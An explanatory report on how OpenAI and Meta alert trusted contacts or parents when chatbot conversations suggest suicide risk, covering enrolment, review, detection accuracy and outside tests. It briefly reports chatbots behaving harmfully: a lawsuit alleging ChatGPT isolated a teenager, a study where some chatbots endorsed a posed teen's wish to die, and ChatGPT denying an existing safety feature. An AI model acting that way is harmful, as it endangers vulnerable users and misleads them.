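# Family and friends as a safety net for other people's chatbot use

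## What is asked of people who are made part of a chatbot's safety net?

Some AI chatbot companies now contact a user's family or friends when the user's conversations with the chatbot suggest a risk of suicide. OpenAI began alerting parents of teenagers who use ChatGPT in September 2025 and added a version for adult users in May 2026. Meta followed in July 2026 with messages to parents about their children's conversations with Meta AI. These features could affect many people. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports an estimate, based on OpenAI data, that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT.

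Earlier safeguards stayed inside the conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes how the company had, since early 2023, trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions, respond with sympathy and refer the user to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. The user decided whether to call. The newer features involve another person, who in most cases is untrained and unpaid for the task and may never have opened the app.

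A *lay overseer* is an untrained person whom a product asks to respond to signs of danger in someone else's AI use. The *provider* is the company that runs the chatbot, the *user* is the person who talks with it, and an *alert* is a message to the lay overseer about a possible danger. A *trusted contact* is an adult whom another adult, the user, has named to receive alerts. (With capitals, Trusted Contact is OpenAI's name for the feature.) A *linked parent* is a parent or guardian who has connected their account to a teenager's.

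Other people who deal with the same crises are in a different position from family and friends. A *trained reviewer* works for the provider, checks the flagged conversation and decides whether to send an alert. Reviewers have instructions, colleagues and set working hours, but they don't know the user. A clinician has learned to assess suicide risk, can treat its underlying causes, and owes the patient duties that a licensing body enforces. An emergency service can send someone to the user's home at any hour, whether or not the user agrees.

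The lay overseer has none of this, but does have the user's phone number, usually the user's trust, and some idea of what the user is like on an ordinary day. Knowing the user is valuable because the reviewer, who has seen the conversation, has never met them. But families have to do everything the current systems ask of them without having seen the conversation themselves.

### Why providers turned to families

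On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had become Adam's confidant and isolated him from the people who loved him, and that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide but the company never stopped the conversations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Among other things, they asked for parental consent and parental controls for minors (Los Angeles Times, 2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and said in court that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

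The courts will have to weigh those claims, but the two figures are compatible. If both are right, software repeatedly detected the danger, and its advice went to the boy himself. ChatGPT had no parent alerts at the time.

On the day the Raines filed their lawsuit, OpenAI published a post on helping people in crisis. It said it was considering letting users save emergency contacts whom they could message with one click, with suggested wording to help them start. It was also considering letting users opt in to have ChatGPT contact a designated person for them in severe cases. A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI promised that parents would be able to receive notifications of "acute distress" within the next month. On 29 September, it announced in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that these notifications were available.

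The order of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that the lawsuit made OpenAI move faster. OpenAI wrote that it had begun building family features earlier in the year, and it attributed the August post to several unnamed "recent heartbreaking cases".

The August post discusses some alternatives to relying on families. OpenAI considered a network of licensed therapists whom people could reach through ChatGPT, but warned that this would "take time and careful work". The company already referred some users who threatened other people to the police, but it said it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for the privacy of what people tell ChatGPT. This left a wide gap between giving someone a phone number to call and involving the police. A parent or friend could fill that gap because they are already available, free to the provider, and less intrusive than the police. OpenAI does not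 give this explanation itself; it is an inference from the options in the post.

The reason OpenAI gives is protection. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) cites expert guidance that social connection is among the most important things that lower suicide risk. Some people at risk seem to want something similar. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs the suicide prevention charity Now Matters Now, told NPR about focus groups with members of her peer support groups, who live with suicidal thoughts or have survived an attempt. They liked the idea of naming somebody in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

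### Trusted Contact, step by step

The feature does nothing until the user sets it up. According to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*, the user opens ChatGPT's settings, enters one person's name and email address, and preferably a phone number, then ticks a consent box and saves. User and contact must both be 18 or over (19 in South Korea), and each account can have only one contact. The feature covers only personal accounts, so it doesn't apply to conversations in an employer's or university's workspace. It also didn't work in voice conversations as of September 2026, when a spokesperson told NPR that OpenAI was working on it.

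OpenAI advises users to pick someone they know well, can usually reach and can be honest with, and to talk to that person first. It offers sample sentences, including one that proposes a phone call as the best kind of check-in and asks what would suit the other person. The advice is sensible, but users have to follow it alone. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that mental health providers are trained to work out with a patient who such contacts should be, and that a bot can't replicate that process. She added that people who are seriously thinking about suicide tend to believe they are a burden on others. That belief makes it hard to ask a friend to be on call.

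The person named then gets an invitation by email, text message or WhatsApp, or inside ChatGPT if they have an account, though they don't need one. The invitation explains the role and identifies the user. The person has one week to accept. If they decline or don't respond, the feature stays off and OpenAI prompts the user to choose somebody else. The user is told only that the person is unable to take part at this time, not why. OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact* adds that if the person actively declines, the same user cannot invite them again.

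So the contact consents to this particular role, but OpenAI receives their name and address when the user nominates them, before they have agreed to anything. The company says it uses these details to run the feature and keep it secure, and that it may share them with service providers, and with authorities when the law or safety requires it.

After accepting, the contact will probably hear nothing for a long time, and may never hear anything. OpenAI says the situations that would lead to a notification are rare. Automated systems monitor the user's conversations for signs of a serious safety concern. In May 2026, OpenAI described the trigger as talk of *self-harm* that indicates such a concern. Its later help pages, including *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, say *suicide* instead.

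People can injure themselves without wanting to die, and many people who think about suicide have never injured themselves. The later wording is narrower on its face, and a message about suicide gives a contact more cause for alarm than one that mentions self-harm. OpenAI may have changed what its systems detect, or it may equally have changed only the description to match what they had detected all along. A contact who accepted in May and one who accepted in September could reasonably have different ideas of what they had agreed to.

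When the systems flag a conversation, ChatGPT first warns the user that OpenAI may notify their trusted contact. In the May description, it also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact themselves and suggests ways to start the conversation. This is the milder idea from August 2025, now a step before the stronger one. OpenAI states that no reviewer will see the flagged conversation and no alert will go out unless the user has received this notice. Users can remove their contact in settings at any time, and the published steps make no exception for the period between the notice and the alert, so a user who regrets the arrangement at that point can apparently still end it.

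Next, a small team of specially trained people reviews the case. OpenAI promises human review before every alert and says it will "strive" to complete it in under an hour. By the time the contact receives the alert, the conversation behind it may have ended some time ago, and the user may have gone to sleep, felt better, or be in much greater danger.

If the reviewers find that the conversation may indicate a serious safety concern, OpenAI sends the alert by email, text message, WhatsApp or in-app notification. In its short published sample, OpenAI names the user, says they discussed suicide in a way that may be serious, explains why the recipient is getting the message, and asks the recipient to reach out. The sample includes no transcript or details of the chat. OpenAI justifies this omission on the grounds of the user's privacy, but others dispute it. OpenAI also warns that its systems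 may have misread the conversation, links to guidance, and advises the recipient to call emergency services or a crisis line if they are worried about immediate safety.

Ending the arrangement is easier for the user than for the contact. The user can remove the contact in settings, and the contact receives a brief notice. A contact who wants to stop after accepting has to write to OpenAI's support staff, quoting the address or number that received the invitation. The removal can take up to a week, and an alert could presumably still arrive during that time. If a contact gets a new phone number, the user can't edit the entry and has to delete it and start again. The user then has no trusted contact until that person accepts a second invitation.

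### Alerts to parents

Unlike a trusted contact, who agrees to one thing, a parent who links accounts with a teenager agrees to a bundle of features that includes safety alerts. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* lists the settings a linked parent can manage, including quiet hours, voice mode, image generation and extra filters on sensitive content. Safety notifications are on by default once the accounts are linked, so a mother who links them to keep ChatGPT off at night also becomes a lay overseer unless she opts out.

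Either the parent or the teenager can send the invitation to link accounts, and the other has to accept. A parent can link to several teenagers, but a teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time, so if a teenager has two parents, only one gets the alerts and has to pass them on to the other. In August 2025 OpenAI had considered letting teenagers name their own emergency contact, with parental oversight, but the present features don't offer that. Trusted Contact is only for adults, so a 15-year-old who would rather turn to an aunt or a teacher can't nominate one.

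Automated systems look for prompts that indicate a serious self-harm concern, and a small team of specially trained reviewers then checks for signs of acute distress. The steps OpenAI lists for alerting parents don't include the advance notice that adult users get. Parents learn the type of concern and get links to crisis lines and other support, but they don't see the conversation. When OpenAI launched the feature, it acknowledged that it would sometimes alert parents when there was no real danger, and wrote that it preferred this to staying silent.

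OpenAI also tells parents when it bans a linked teenager's account over conversations relating to acts of violence. Responding to this is quite different from checking on a child who may be suicidal. The child may be angry, may be a danger to somebody else, or may have written something that reviewers misunderstood. OpenAI includes support resources with its self-harm alerts, whereas after a ban parents can count on being told what action OpenAI took and how to contact Support.

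Teenagers cannot change the settings their parents manage, but they can unlink the accounts, and OpenAI then notifies the parent. When OpenAI identifies an account holder as 18 or older, it removes the parental controls, stops the alerts, and notifies both the account holder and the parent. The account holder can then set up Trusted Contact and could name the same parent. Nobody receives alerts about them until they name someone and that person accepts.

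Meta applied the same idea to search. In February 2026, it announced in *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) that Instagram would notify parents whose teenagers repeatedly tried to search for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short time. Meta set the threshold at a few searches because it reasoned that too many needless alerts would make all of them less useful. The alerts began in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and by August they had reached supervising parents worldwide.

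The July announcement, Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress*, extended this to conversations with Meta AI, again in those four countries first, with the rest of the world to follow by the end of the year. Meta built a separate AI system to flag relevant chats, such as those in which a teenager makes a clear reference to hurting themselves, even a subtle one. A person reviews every flagged chat before an alert goes out. Meta says it does this because an alert may distress a parent. It ties the review to a period in which it is still improving detection, so the review may not be permanent. Meta will alert the parent even when the teenager's intent is ambiguous, and it accepts that some parents will get alerts without real cause for concern.

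These alerts go to parents who use supervision, Meta's version of linked accounts. The parent and teenager must both agree to it, and either can end it at any time; the other then gets a notice. Here too, a teenager can have only one supervising parent, according to Meta's *Support your teen with supervision*. A teenager who ends supervision has 24 hours to undo the decision and cannot set it up with a different parent during that time, according to Meta's *Remove supervision*.

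Parents who use Meta's supervision tools get a little context that OpenAI's alerts don't provide. According to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, they can see up to ten topics that their teenager raised with Meta AI in the previous seven days, but not the questions or answers. The topics are very broad. "Health and Well-being" covers physical health, emotional health, healthcare and substance use, so it could refer to a sprained ankle or to despair. A parent who opens the dashboard after an alert will find little there to help them judge how serious things are, but the topics may help them start a conversation, which is the use Meta recommends.

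Google also appears to be preparing alerts for parents. *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck and AssembleDebug, 2026) describes unreleased text in Google's Android app that tells young users their parent will be informed if Gemini, Google's chatbot, detects chats about hurting themselves. Google had not launched the feature as of early November 2026, and features found in unreleased code sometimes never reach the public. Schenck wondered whether a standing notice might stop teenagers from bringing up the subject at all, which would leave their parents knowing less than before.

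The three systems in operation compare as follows.

| | Trusted Contact in ChatGPT (adults) | ChatGPT alerts to linked parents | Meta AI alerts to supervising parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who consents** | The user nominates one adult, who must accept within a week | Parent and teenager both agree to link accounts; alerts are then on by default | Parent and teenager both agree to supervision, which brings the alerts with it |
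| **What triggers an alert** | Talk of suicide that indicates a serious safety concern (in May 2026: self-harm) | Signs of a serious self-harm concern; separately, a ban over conversations relating to violence | A chat that suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm, ambiguous cases included |
| **Who reviews it** | Software flags the chat, ChatGPT warns the user, trained reviewers decide | Software flags the chat, trained reviewers decide | Software flags the chat, a person checks it before any alert |
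| **What the provider discloses** | The user's name and the general reason; no transcript | The kind of concern, any ban, support links for self-harm; no transcript | That the teenager may be at risk, with expert resources; no transcript. Separately, up to ten broad topics from the past week |
| **How one leaves** | The user removes the contact in settings; the contact writes to Support and may wait a week | Either side unlinks, and the parent hears of it if the teenager does; ends when the teenager turns 18 | Either side ends supervision and the other gets a notice; a teenager has 24 hours to undo it |

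### Who calls the emergency services

The provider can get help to somebody by alerting a relative. It can also call for help itself, and the two companies have taken different approaches to this.

Meta already alerts emergency services when it becomes aware of a Facebook or Instagram post that suggests a credible risk of suicide. Meta says it made more than 19,000 such referrals worldwide in the year before its July 2026 announcement, or over 50 a day. Responders may then perform a wellness check, which means they visit the person to see whether they are all right. Meta is now building a way to alert emergency services when a conversation with Meta AI suggests an imminent risk of suicide, for adults as well as teenagers. In July this was still a plan, and Meta had given no date for it.

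OpenAI has been more reluctant to involve the authorities. In August 2025 it said it would not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement. A month later it softened this position a little, writing that it was working out how to reach emergency services if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not get hold of a parent. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* gives an imminent and credible risk of harm to *others* as the ground for notifying the police. The company adds that in some sensitive cases it may contact people "who are best positioned to help".

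This difference matters a good deal to the friend or relative who gets an alert. If the provider itself calls an ambulance in the worst cases, they can treat the alert as a request for a conversation and hope that somebody else is dealing with the emergency. If the provider doesn't, they may be the only person who both knows of the danger and can call for help. Trusted Contact, as OpenAI describes it, looks much more like the second arrangement. The company repeatedly says that the feature is not an emergency service, and both the alert and the guidance leave the contact to decide whether to call one.

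### The tasks and the disclaimer

OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* gives the fullest description of the job. It first describes the contact's role as checking in, listening, and helping the person connect with more support if they need it, but the detailed instructions that follow involve considerably more.

Suppose a woman gets an alert at ten in the evening about her brother, who lives in another town. OpenAI advises her to try to find a private moment to talk. She can open in general terms, for instance by telling him she has been thinking about him. OpenAI also advises her to let him set the pace, ask open questions and resist the urge to solve the problem. If she is worried about suicide, as the alert gives her good reason to be, the advice is to ask him plainly whether he is thinking of ending his life. OpenAI reassures contacts that, according to research, asking does not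 increase suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

If he says yes, she should keep talking with him and find out whether he is thinking of doing something today or soon, and what would help him feel safe now. She shouldn't tell him that it's not so bad, that he has so much to live for, or how much his death would hurt her, though many loving sisters would probably say one of these first. Then she should help him find other support, for example by looking up a professional with him, or by calling a crisis line together and staying with him during the call. Before they finish, she should agree with him on a time to check in again.

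This applies if he answers and wants to talk. If he doesn't want to talk, she should respect that, as long as she believes he can stay safe for now. If she can't reach him, she should try another way and consider asking someone else he trusts to check on him. She should call the emergency services if he may be in immediate danger, has a plan to harm himself or can't stay safe, or if she doesn't feel safe herself.

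This advice is useful, and most of it is what a thoughtful friend would want to know. But choosing which part to follow requires judging how much danger another person is in, which is the hardest part of what clinicians and crisis line workers do. The sister has to make that judgement late in the evening, perhaps by phone, without seeing the words that led the reviewers to write to her. The alert also warns her that it may be based on a misreading.

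The instructions come with a disclaimer, but its wording varies. The sample alert states that the contact is not responsible for keeping the user safe, or for acting as a counsellor or crisis responder. OpenAI's guidance likewise says that being a trusted contact "does not make you responsible for the person's safety", but elsewhere on the same page it says that contacts are not *solely* responsible, which implies that they have some share of the responsibility. A worried contact who reads closely could come away thinking either that they share responsibility or that they have none.

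On a charitable reading, which is probably the one OpenAI intends, the company is asking people to try to help without holding them responsible for the result. We ask the same of passers-by when someone collapses, and we don't blame them if the person dies. People may be more willing to accept the role if they know they won't be blamed for the outcome. Whatever its legal effect, the disclaimer is also accurate, since no friend or relative can guarantee another adult's safety.

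OpenAI assures contacts that they are one part of a broader support network of friends, family, professionals, helplines and emergency services. That is comforting only if someone else takes on the responsibility the contact is told they don't carry alone. For some users, the contact may be most of the network, and the alert doesn't show whether that is the case or whether anyone else knows. OpenAI also says that it is not an emergency service or a crisis response system, and warns users not to rely on the feature alone for their safety. Taken literally, these statements leave responsibility for the user's safety with the user, at least until someone makes a call.

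Linked parents are in a different position. OpenAI cautions them that alerts are no substitute for professional care or emergency services, but nothing on its parental controls page releases them from responsibility for the child. This is unsurprising, because parents are responsible for their children with or without an alert. An alert changes what they know and when they can be said to have known it.

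## How often does an alert reach someone who needs help?

There is no public figure for how often the alerts that OpenAI and Meta send reach someone who needs help. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the American service Crisis Text Line, found almost no research on how well chatbots in public use detect suicide risk during real conversations. A handful of tests and some data from related systems at least indicate where alerts are likely to fail.

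An alert can help only if six things happen. The user must have a trusted contact or a linked parent, the danger must show in the chat, software must flag it, and a reviewer must agree. The recipient must then read the message in time and act on it. (The next section discusses whether an untrained person's action does any good.) The chances multiply, so if each step works nine times in ten, all six work only 53% of the time.

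### Who has anyone to alert

More people probably drop out at the first step than at any other. When NPR looked into Trusted Contact in September 2026, it found that ChatGPT had never mentioned the feature to the reporter, her editor or several other users they asked. A colleague then opened a new account. The app had her choose a voice but didn't mention Trusted Contact. When she asked about it, the chatbot said it could see no such feature and suggested she might be thinking of another app. It corrected itself only after the reporter insisted. This was one trial by one newsroom, in voice mode, which the feature didn't cover, so it doesn't show what every new user sees. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no numbers.

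OpenAI's spokesperson also said that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a trusted contact when a user shows suicidal thoughts and significant distress. Because the contact still has to accept the invitation, one suggested during a crisis will often not be in place until the crisis is over. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that the feature should ideally be offered to everyone before any emergency. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist whose focus groups liked the idea of naming someone in advance, tried the set-up herself and found it simple, though she thought it might have been harder if she had been very upset.

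The people in her focus groups already attended peer support. Jennifer Lockman, who had pointed out that people at risk often see themselves as a burden, expects more reluctance from those who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. Both psychologists can be right, since Trusted Contact may appeal most to people who already know that talking to someone helps, and least to those who have nobody else watching over them.

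The figures for parents are a little better, but they are old or partial, and none concerns ChatGPT. Fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on by the end of 2022, according to unnamed sources in a Washington Post report relayed by Social Media Today. Meta said in May 2026 that the number of supervised American teenagers on Instagram had more than doubled in a year (Mathur, 2026). With no total given, they could still be a small minority. In a survey by the Family Online Safety Institute and the polling firm Ipsos, reported by Fortune (2025), 47% of parents made full use of the controls available to them. The survey asked about controls such as web filters and time limits, which require less of a family than linking a teenager's chatbot account.

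The system also misses some teenagers because they gave a false age. OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behaviour, and told Fried (2026, *Not safe for kids*) that this can take up to two weeks. A parent who has linked one of a teenager's accounts will get no alerts about a second, unlinked one.

If, for illustration, one in ten at-risk users had someone to alert, even flawless software and reviewers would leave nine in ten uncovered. Doubling enrolment would then help far more than any improvement in detection.

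### What shows in the chat

Some people in danger never mention it to a chatbot, and others mention it in ways that software is bad at recognising. Zuromski and colleagues found that chatbots handle obviously high or obviously low risk best. They do worse when someone hints, uses a euphemism, or reveals warning signs gradually over many messages, which is how teenagers tend to talk about suicide. In one study they describe, researchers posing as a teenage girl told several chatbots that she wanted to join her AI friends in eternity, and 30% supported the wish.

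Most of this research tests how a chatbot replies to a single invented message. Alert software has a different task and may perform better, especially if it can read the whole conversation, but it still relies on what the user writes. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that when its systems failed to block harmful content, it was usually because the software had underestimated how serious the content was. If alert software also underestimates seriousness, it will miss the less obvious cases.

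### Why most flags can be wrong

Three measures describe how well a detection system works. *Sensitivity* is the share of people at risk whom the system flags. *Specificity* is the share of people not at risk whom it does not flag. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that concern a person who is at risk. This last measure is the one that matters to a mother who receives an alert, and it depends heavily on how rare the danger is.

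In this example, 1,500 of a million users are at risk. That share comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The other figures are invented. The software flags 90% of the users at risk and 1% of the rest. Trained reviewers then pass on 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the mistaken ones.

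| | At risk | Not at risk | Share at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All users** | 1,500 | 998,500 | 0.15% |
| **Flagged by software** | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| **Alerts after human review** | 1,215 | about 499 | 71% |

Even software that sounds excellent thus flags about seven people who are not at risk for every one who is. It wrongly flags only about 1% of the people who are not at risk, but there are nearly a million of them. The reviewers correct most of these mistakes, but they also dismiss 135 people who are at risk. The software had already missed 150, so the system misses 285 in all, or 19% of the people at risk.

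OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

The result depends much more on some assumptions than on others. Raising the software's sensitivity from 90% to 99% increases the share of flags that are right only from 12% to 13%, while raising its specificity from 99% to 99.9% increases that share to 57%. The reviewers matter just as much. If they passed 20% of the mistaken flags instead of 5%, only 38% of the alerts would be right. OpenAI and Meta give none of these rates in their descriptions of their alerts.

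The starting share of 0.15% is also uncertain. OpenAI calls it a best estimate that may change materially, and warns that with events this rare, small differences in measurement change the numbers a lot. It counts people whose conversations contain certain signs, who may not be the same people a clinician would consider at risk. It also covers all users, while alerts can only concern those who have enrolled. Adults who choose a trusted contact may well do so because they have been suicidal before. If 1.5% of them were at risk, ten times the general share, 96% of alerts in the example would be right. Parents often link accounts for other reasons, such as limiting hours, so there is less reason to expect a higher share among enrolled teenagers.

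Reviewers' workload also limits how many flags the software can raise. The software in the example produces about 11,300 flags per million users. OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users in September 2026. If only 1% of them had a trusted contact, OpenAI's small review team would have to check about 113,000 flags a week. Either very few people have enrolled, or the real software flags far fewer users than the example does, which usually means it misses more people who need help.

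### Tests of ChatGPT's parent alerts

The most detailed outside test is *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families. Testers created more than a dozen free teen accounts, linked each to a parent account, and posed as four teenagers in crisis: one suicidal, one self-harming and two with eating disorders. OpenAI had added alerts about eating disorders in August 2026. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and the testers made the crisis explicit from the first few exchanges. No parent account received an alert.

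The testers did get four alerts from accounts they had used for weeks to run a large set of mental health prompts. Two came before OpenAI launched its teen mode in August, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after. The two after the launch came within an hour. The Youth AI Safety Institute concludes from this that alerts seem to depend on an account's history, and that a teenager's first disclosure, however explicit, may not trigger one.

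OpenAI disputes the test. It told Fried that much of the testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), the company uses that time to check that it is connecting the child to the right adult, and the delay applies only once. OpenAI says that once the accounts are linked, it has committed to alerting parents within an hour. The Youth AI Safety Institute checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than the roughly three hours OpenAI specified and others for more. The institute stands by its interpretation but doesn't say how many accounts fell into each group, and the strength of the finding depends on that number.

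Explanations other than the institute's also fit. The new accounts were free and freshly linked, while the accounts known to have produced alerts were paid and had been in use for weeks. Any of these differences might explain the missing alerts. OpenAI has offered no explanation for the failures on accounts linked for more than three hours. For the others, parents would want to know about the delay, since a father who links accounts on the evening he becomes worried is not covered that evening. OpenAI updated its help page to mention the delay only after the test.

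The testers' 450 prompts produced two alerts, a result that made headlines but is less damaging than it sounds. The prompts covered many conditions and all came from one account. Psychiatrists had judged that 251 of them called for a crisis resource such as a helpline number, which is a lower bar than contacting a parent. A parent wouldn't want 251 messages about one child, and one alert per subject may be about right if it comes promptly. But a parent would want another alert if the problem continued or got worse, and the testers got no repeat alerts. The alerts also didn't give the time of the conversation, so a parent reading one at breakfast couldn't tell whether it was about the past hour or the previous afternoon.

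Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Any bias from this funding would probably favour OpenAI.

### When clinicians make the call

The later steps are easier to see in a study of a different product. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, followed adults in the United States who used Sona, a chatbot built for mental health support. When Sona raised an alert, it went to trained counsellors, who phoned the user directly. The study is something like a best case, because these professionals were on duty and expecting alerts.

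In the first phase, in April 2026, 624 people filled in a standard depression questionnaire, and 81 of them (13%) reported recent thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. The counsellors first tried to reach them after an average of 11 minutes, and got through to 25 (31%). In the second phase, in July, the researchers recruited 650 people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, added text messages to the phone calls, and had an AI model read each conversation after it ended. Over 30 days, 172 people (26.5%) triggered 284 alerts, 50 from conversations and the rest from the questionnaire. The counsellors reached 73 of the 172 (42%).

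So a fast and competent response still failed to reach more than half the people concerned. Of the 99 people whom nobody reached in the second phase, 55 later had at least one more conversation with the chatbot. Glasner and colleagues suggest that some may have been avoiding the call. A brother or a friend might do better than an unknown number, since people tend to pick up for a name they recognise, but we can't tell that from the study.

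When the counsellors did get through, they completed 71 assessments with a short set of screening questions. In 30 of these, the person answered no to everything, including whether they had ever attempted suicide. In 40, there was some sign of risk but no current suicidal thoughts. One person was having suicidal thoughts at the time. The others had still ticked a box or written something that deserved a call, so the system was not exactly wrong to flag them. Someone interviewed later had only been talking about the past. A relative who received the same alerts would have had to tell these cases apart without the screening questions or the training.

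In the one acute case, several attempts at contact failed. The participant had already triggered an alert at the start of the study, and the team had tried phone, email and text without success. A month later the participant triggered another alert and ignored the phone again, but replied to a text and disclosed suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan. The clinician tried the emergency contact the participant had named on joining the study, but couldn't reach that person. The clinician then called the county crisis service, which arranged a visit with the local police. The participant denied any intention of suicide and did not go to hospital. This is only one case, but the emergency contact was unreachable the one time the clinicians needed them, and the response continued because the clinicians had another service to call. An alert that OpenAI sends to a single contact has no such backup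 unless someone creates one.

The study also offers a rare measurement of detection software's accuracy. In test dialogues labelled by clinical experts, the AI model flagged all 58 that showed active suicidal thinking and wrongly flagged only 2 of 309 harmless ones, a specificity of 99.4%. Even at that accuracy, only about 19% of flags among the million users in the example above would be correct before any human review. Because the test was small, the true figure could lie between about 6% and 43%. The harmless set also excluded doubtful dialogues, where most mistakes happen. Glasner and colleagues say they couldn't work out how many disclosures the system missed in real use.

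### False alarms in schools

American schools have had automated monitoring for much longer. Thousands of districts use software such as Gaggle to scan what students write on school accounts for signs of self-harm or violence. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports an Associated Press analysis of records from Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 false alarms caused by homework. Officials also said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

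According to the AI Incident Database, Gaggle says that trained staff check flagged material for false positives before it goes to a school. If they did so in Lawrence, two-thirds of the alerts were non-issues even after human review, and positive predictive value was only about one in three. That is well below the 71% in the example, which assumed good reviewers. The comparison is rough because Gaggle also looks for nudity and threats to others, and it scans essays as well as private conversations. A school official's "non-issue" is also not a clinical finding, so some of those students may have been in trouble that nobody noticed.

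It is unclear whether all this protects anyone. An investigation by The Seattle Times and the Associated Press, summarised in Newsday, found no independent study showing that school monitoring lowers suicide rates. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote a report on the subject for the research organisation RAND, pointed out that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school that has too few counsellors to deal with them. A trusted contact who receives an alert has no counsellors at all to help deal with it.

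### Ambiguity, fatigue and silence

Meta alerts the parent even in doubtful cases, although many alerts may be false, and there is a good argument for this. A needless alert frightens a family for an evening and may damage trust, while a missed one may end in a death. If someone judges a missed alert to be 20 times as bad as a needless one, it makes sense for them to send an alert whenever the chance of real danger is above one in 21, or about 5%. Most alerts near that threshold will be false, but it will still have been right to send them. Teenagers also tend to be ambiguous when they disclose, so a provider that waited for a plain statement would miss many of those it most wants to find.

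The weakness of the argument is that it treats each false alarm as independent of the others. Hospital staff use the term *alarm fatigue* for what happens when people hear many false alarms and respond more slowly to the next alarm, or stop responding. Meta set the threshold for its Instagram search alerts with this in mind. Suppose a strict rule catches 80 of 100 teenagers in danger and parents act on 90% of alerts, so 72 teenagers get a response. A looser rule catches 90, but if the extra false alarms lower the parents' response rate to 75%, only about 68 get one. These numbers are also invented, and the looser rule would help more teenagers if the response rate stayed above 80%.

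We can only guess how strong the effect is among relatives, since the evidence on school monitoring doesn't measure it and a family's situation differs from a school's. The Lawrence district was getting about four alerts a day. A trusted contact may get one in several years and will hardly be numb to it. The family of someone who often talks to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts is at greater risk of ignoring alerts. If they were told after each of the first two that everything was all right, they may leave the third until morning. In the Sona study, a repeat alert revealed the one acute case.

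Relatives can also draw the wrong conclusion from not receiving an alert. The Youth AI Safety Institute worries that parents will place false confidence in safeguards that often don't work. A mother might, for example, have noticed enough to think there is a 10% chance that her son is suicidal. She has linked their accounts and received no alert. If the system caught 81% of all teenagers at risk, as in the example, she could lower her estimate to about 2%. But the 81% applies only to danger that shows in the chat. If just three in ten suicidal teenagers would reveal it to ChatGPT, on the linked account and in text, the system would catch about 24% of them, and her estimate should fall only to 8%. If alerts don't work at all on the account, her estimate should stay at 10%. She can't tell which of these situations she is in, so whatever first made her worry is still a better guide than the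 lack of an alert, and a reason to ask him.

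## Can an untrained person help, and does training make a difference?

No published study seems to have measured what trusted contacts or linked parents achieve after receiving an alert. The nearest evidence concerns *gatekeeper training*, short courses that teach non-professionals to notice suicide risk, ask about it and refer the person to help. Researchers have tried these courses on teachers, nursing students, soldiers, office workers and some parents. The courses clearly change what people know and how confident they feel, but it is much less clear whether they help anyone in danger.

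### What the courses teach

One of the best-known courses is QPR, short for Question, Persuade, Refer. Trainees learn the warning signs of suicide, how to ask someone directly about suicidal thoughts, how to persuade them to accept help, and where to send them. *School-based gatekeeper training programmes in enhancing gatekeepers' cognitions and behaviours* (Mo, Ko and Xin, 2018) reviews 14 studies. The QPR sessions in those studies took one to three hours.

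Mental Health First Aid is longer and broader. The standard course takes 12 hours and covers depression, anxiety, psychosis and drug problems as well as suicidal crises. Betty Kitchener, an educator who had used mental health services herself, and the researcher Tony Jorm developed it in Australia in 2000. They based it on ordinary first aid, in which a bystander helps until a professional takes over or the crisis passes. Trainees learn to approach the person and deal with any immediate crisis, listen without judging, offer support and information, and encourage the person to seek professional and other help. More than two million people had taken the course by 2018, according to *Systematic review and meta-analysis of Mental Health First Aid training* (Morgan, Ross and Reavley, 2018).

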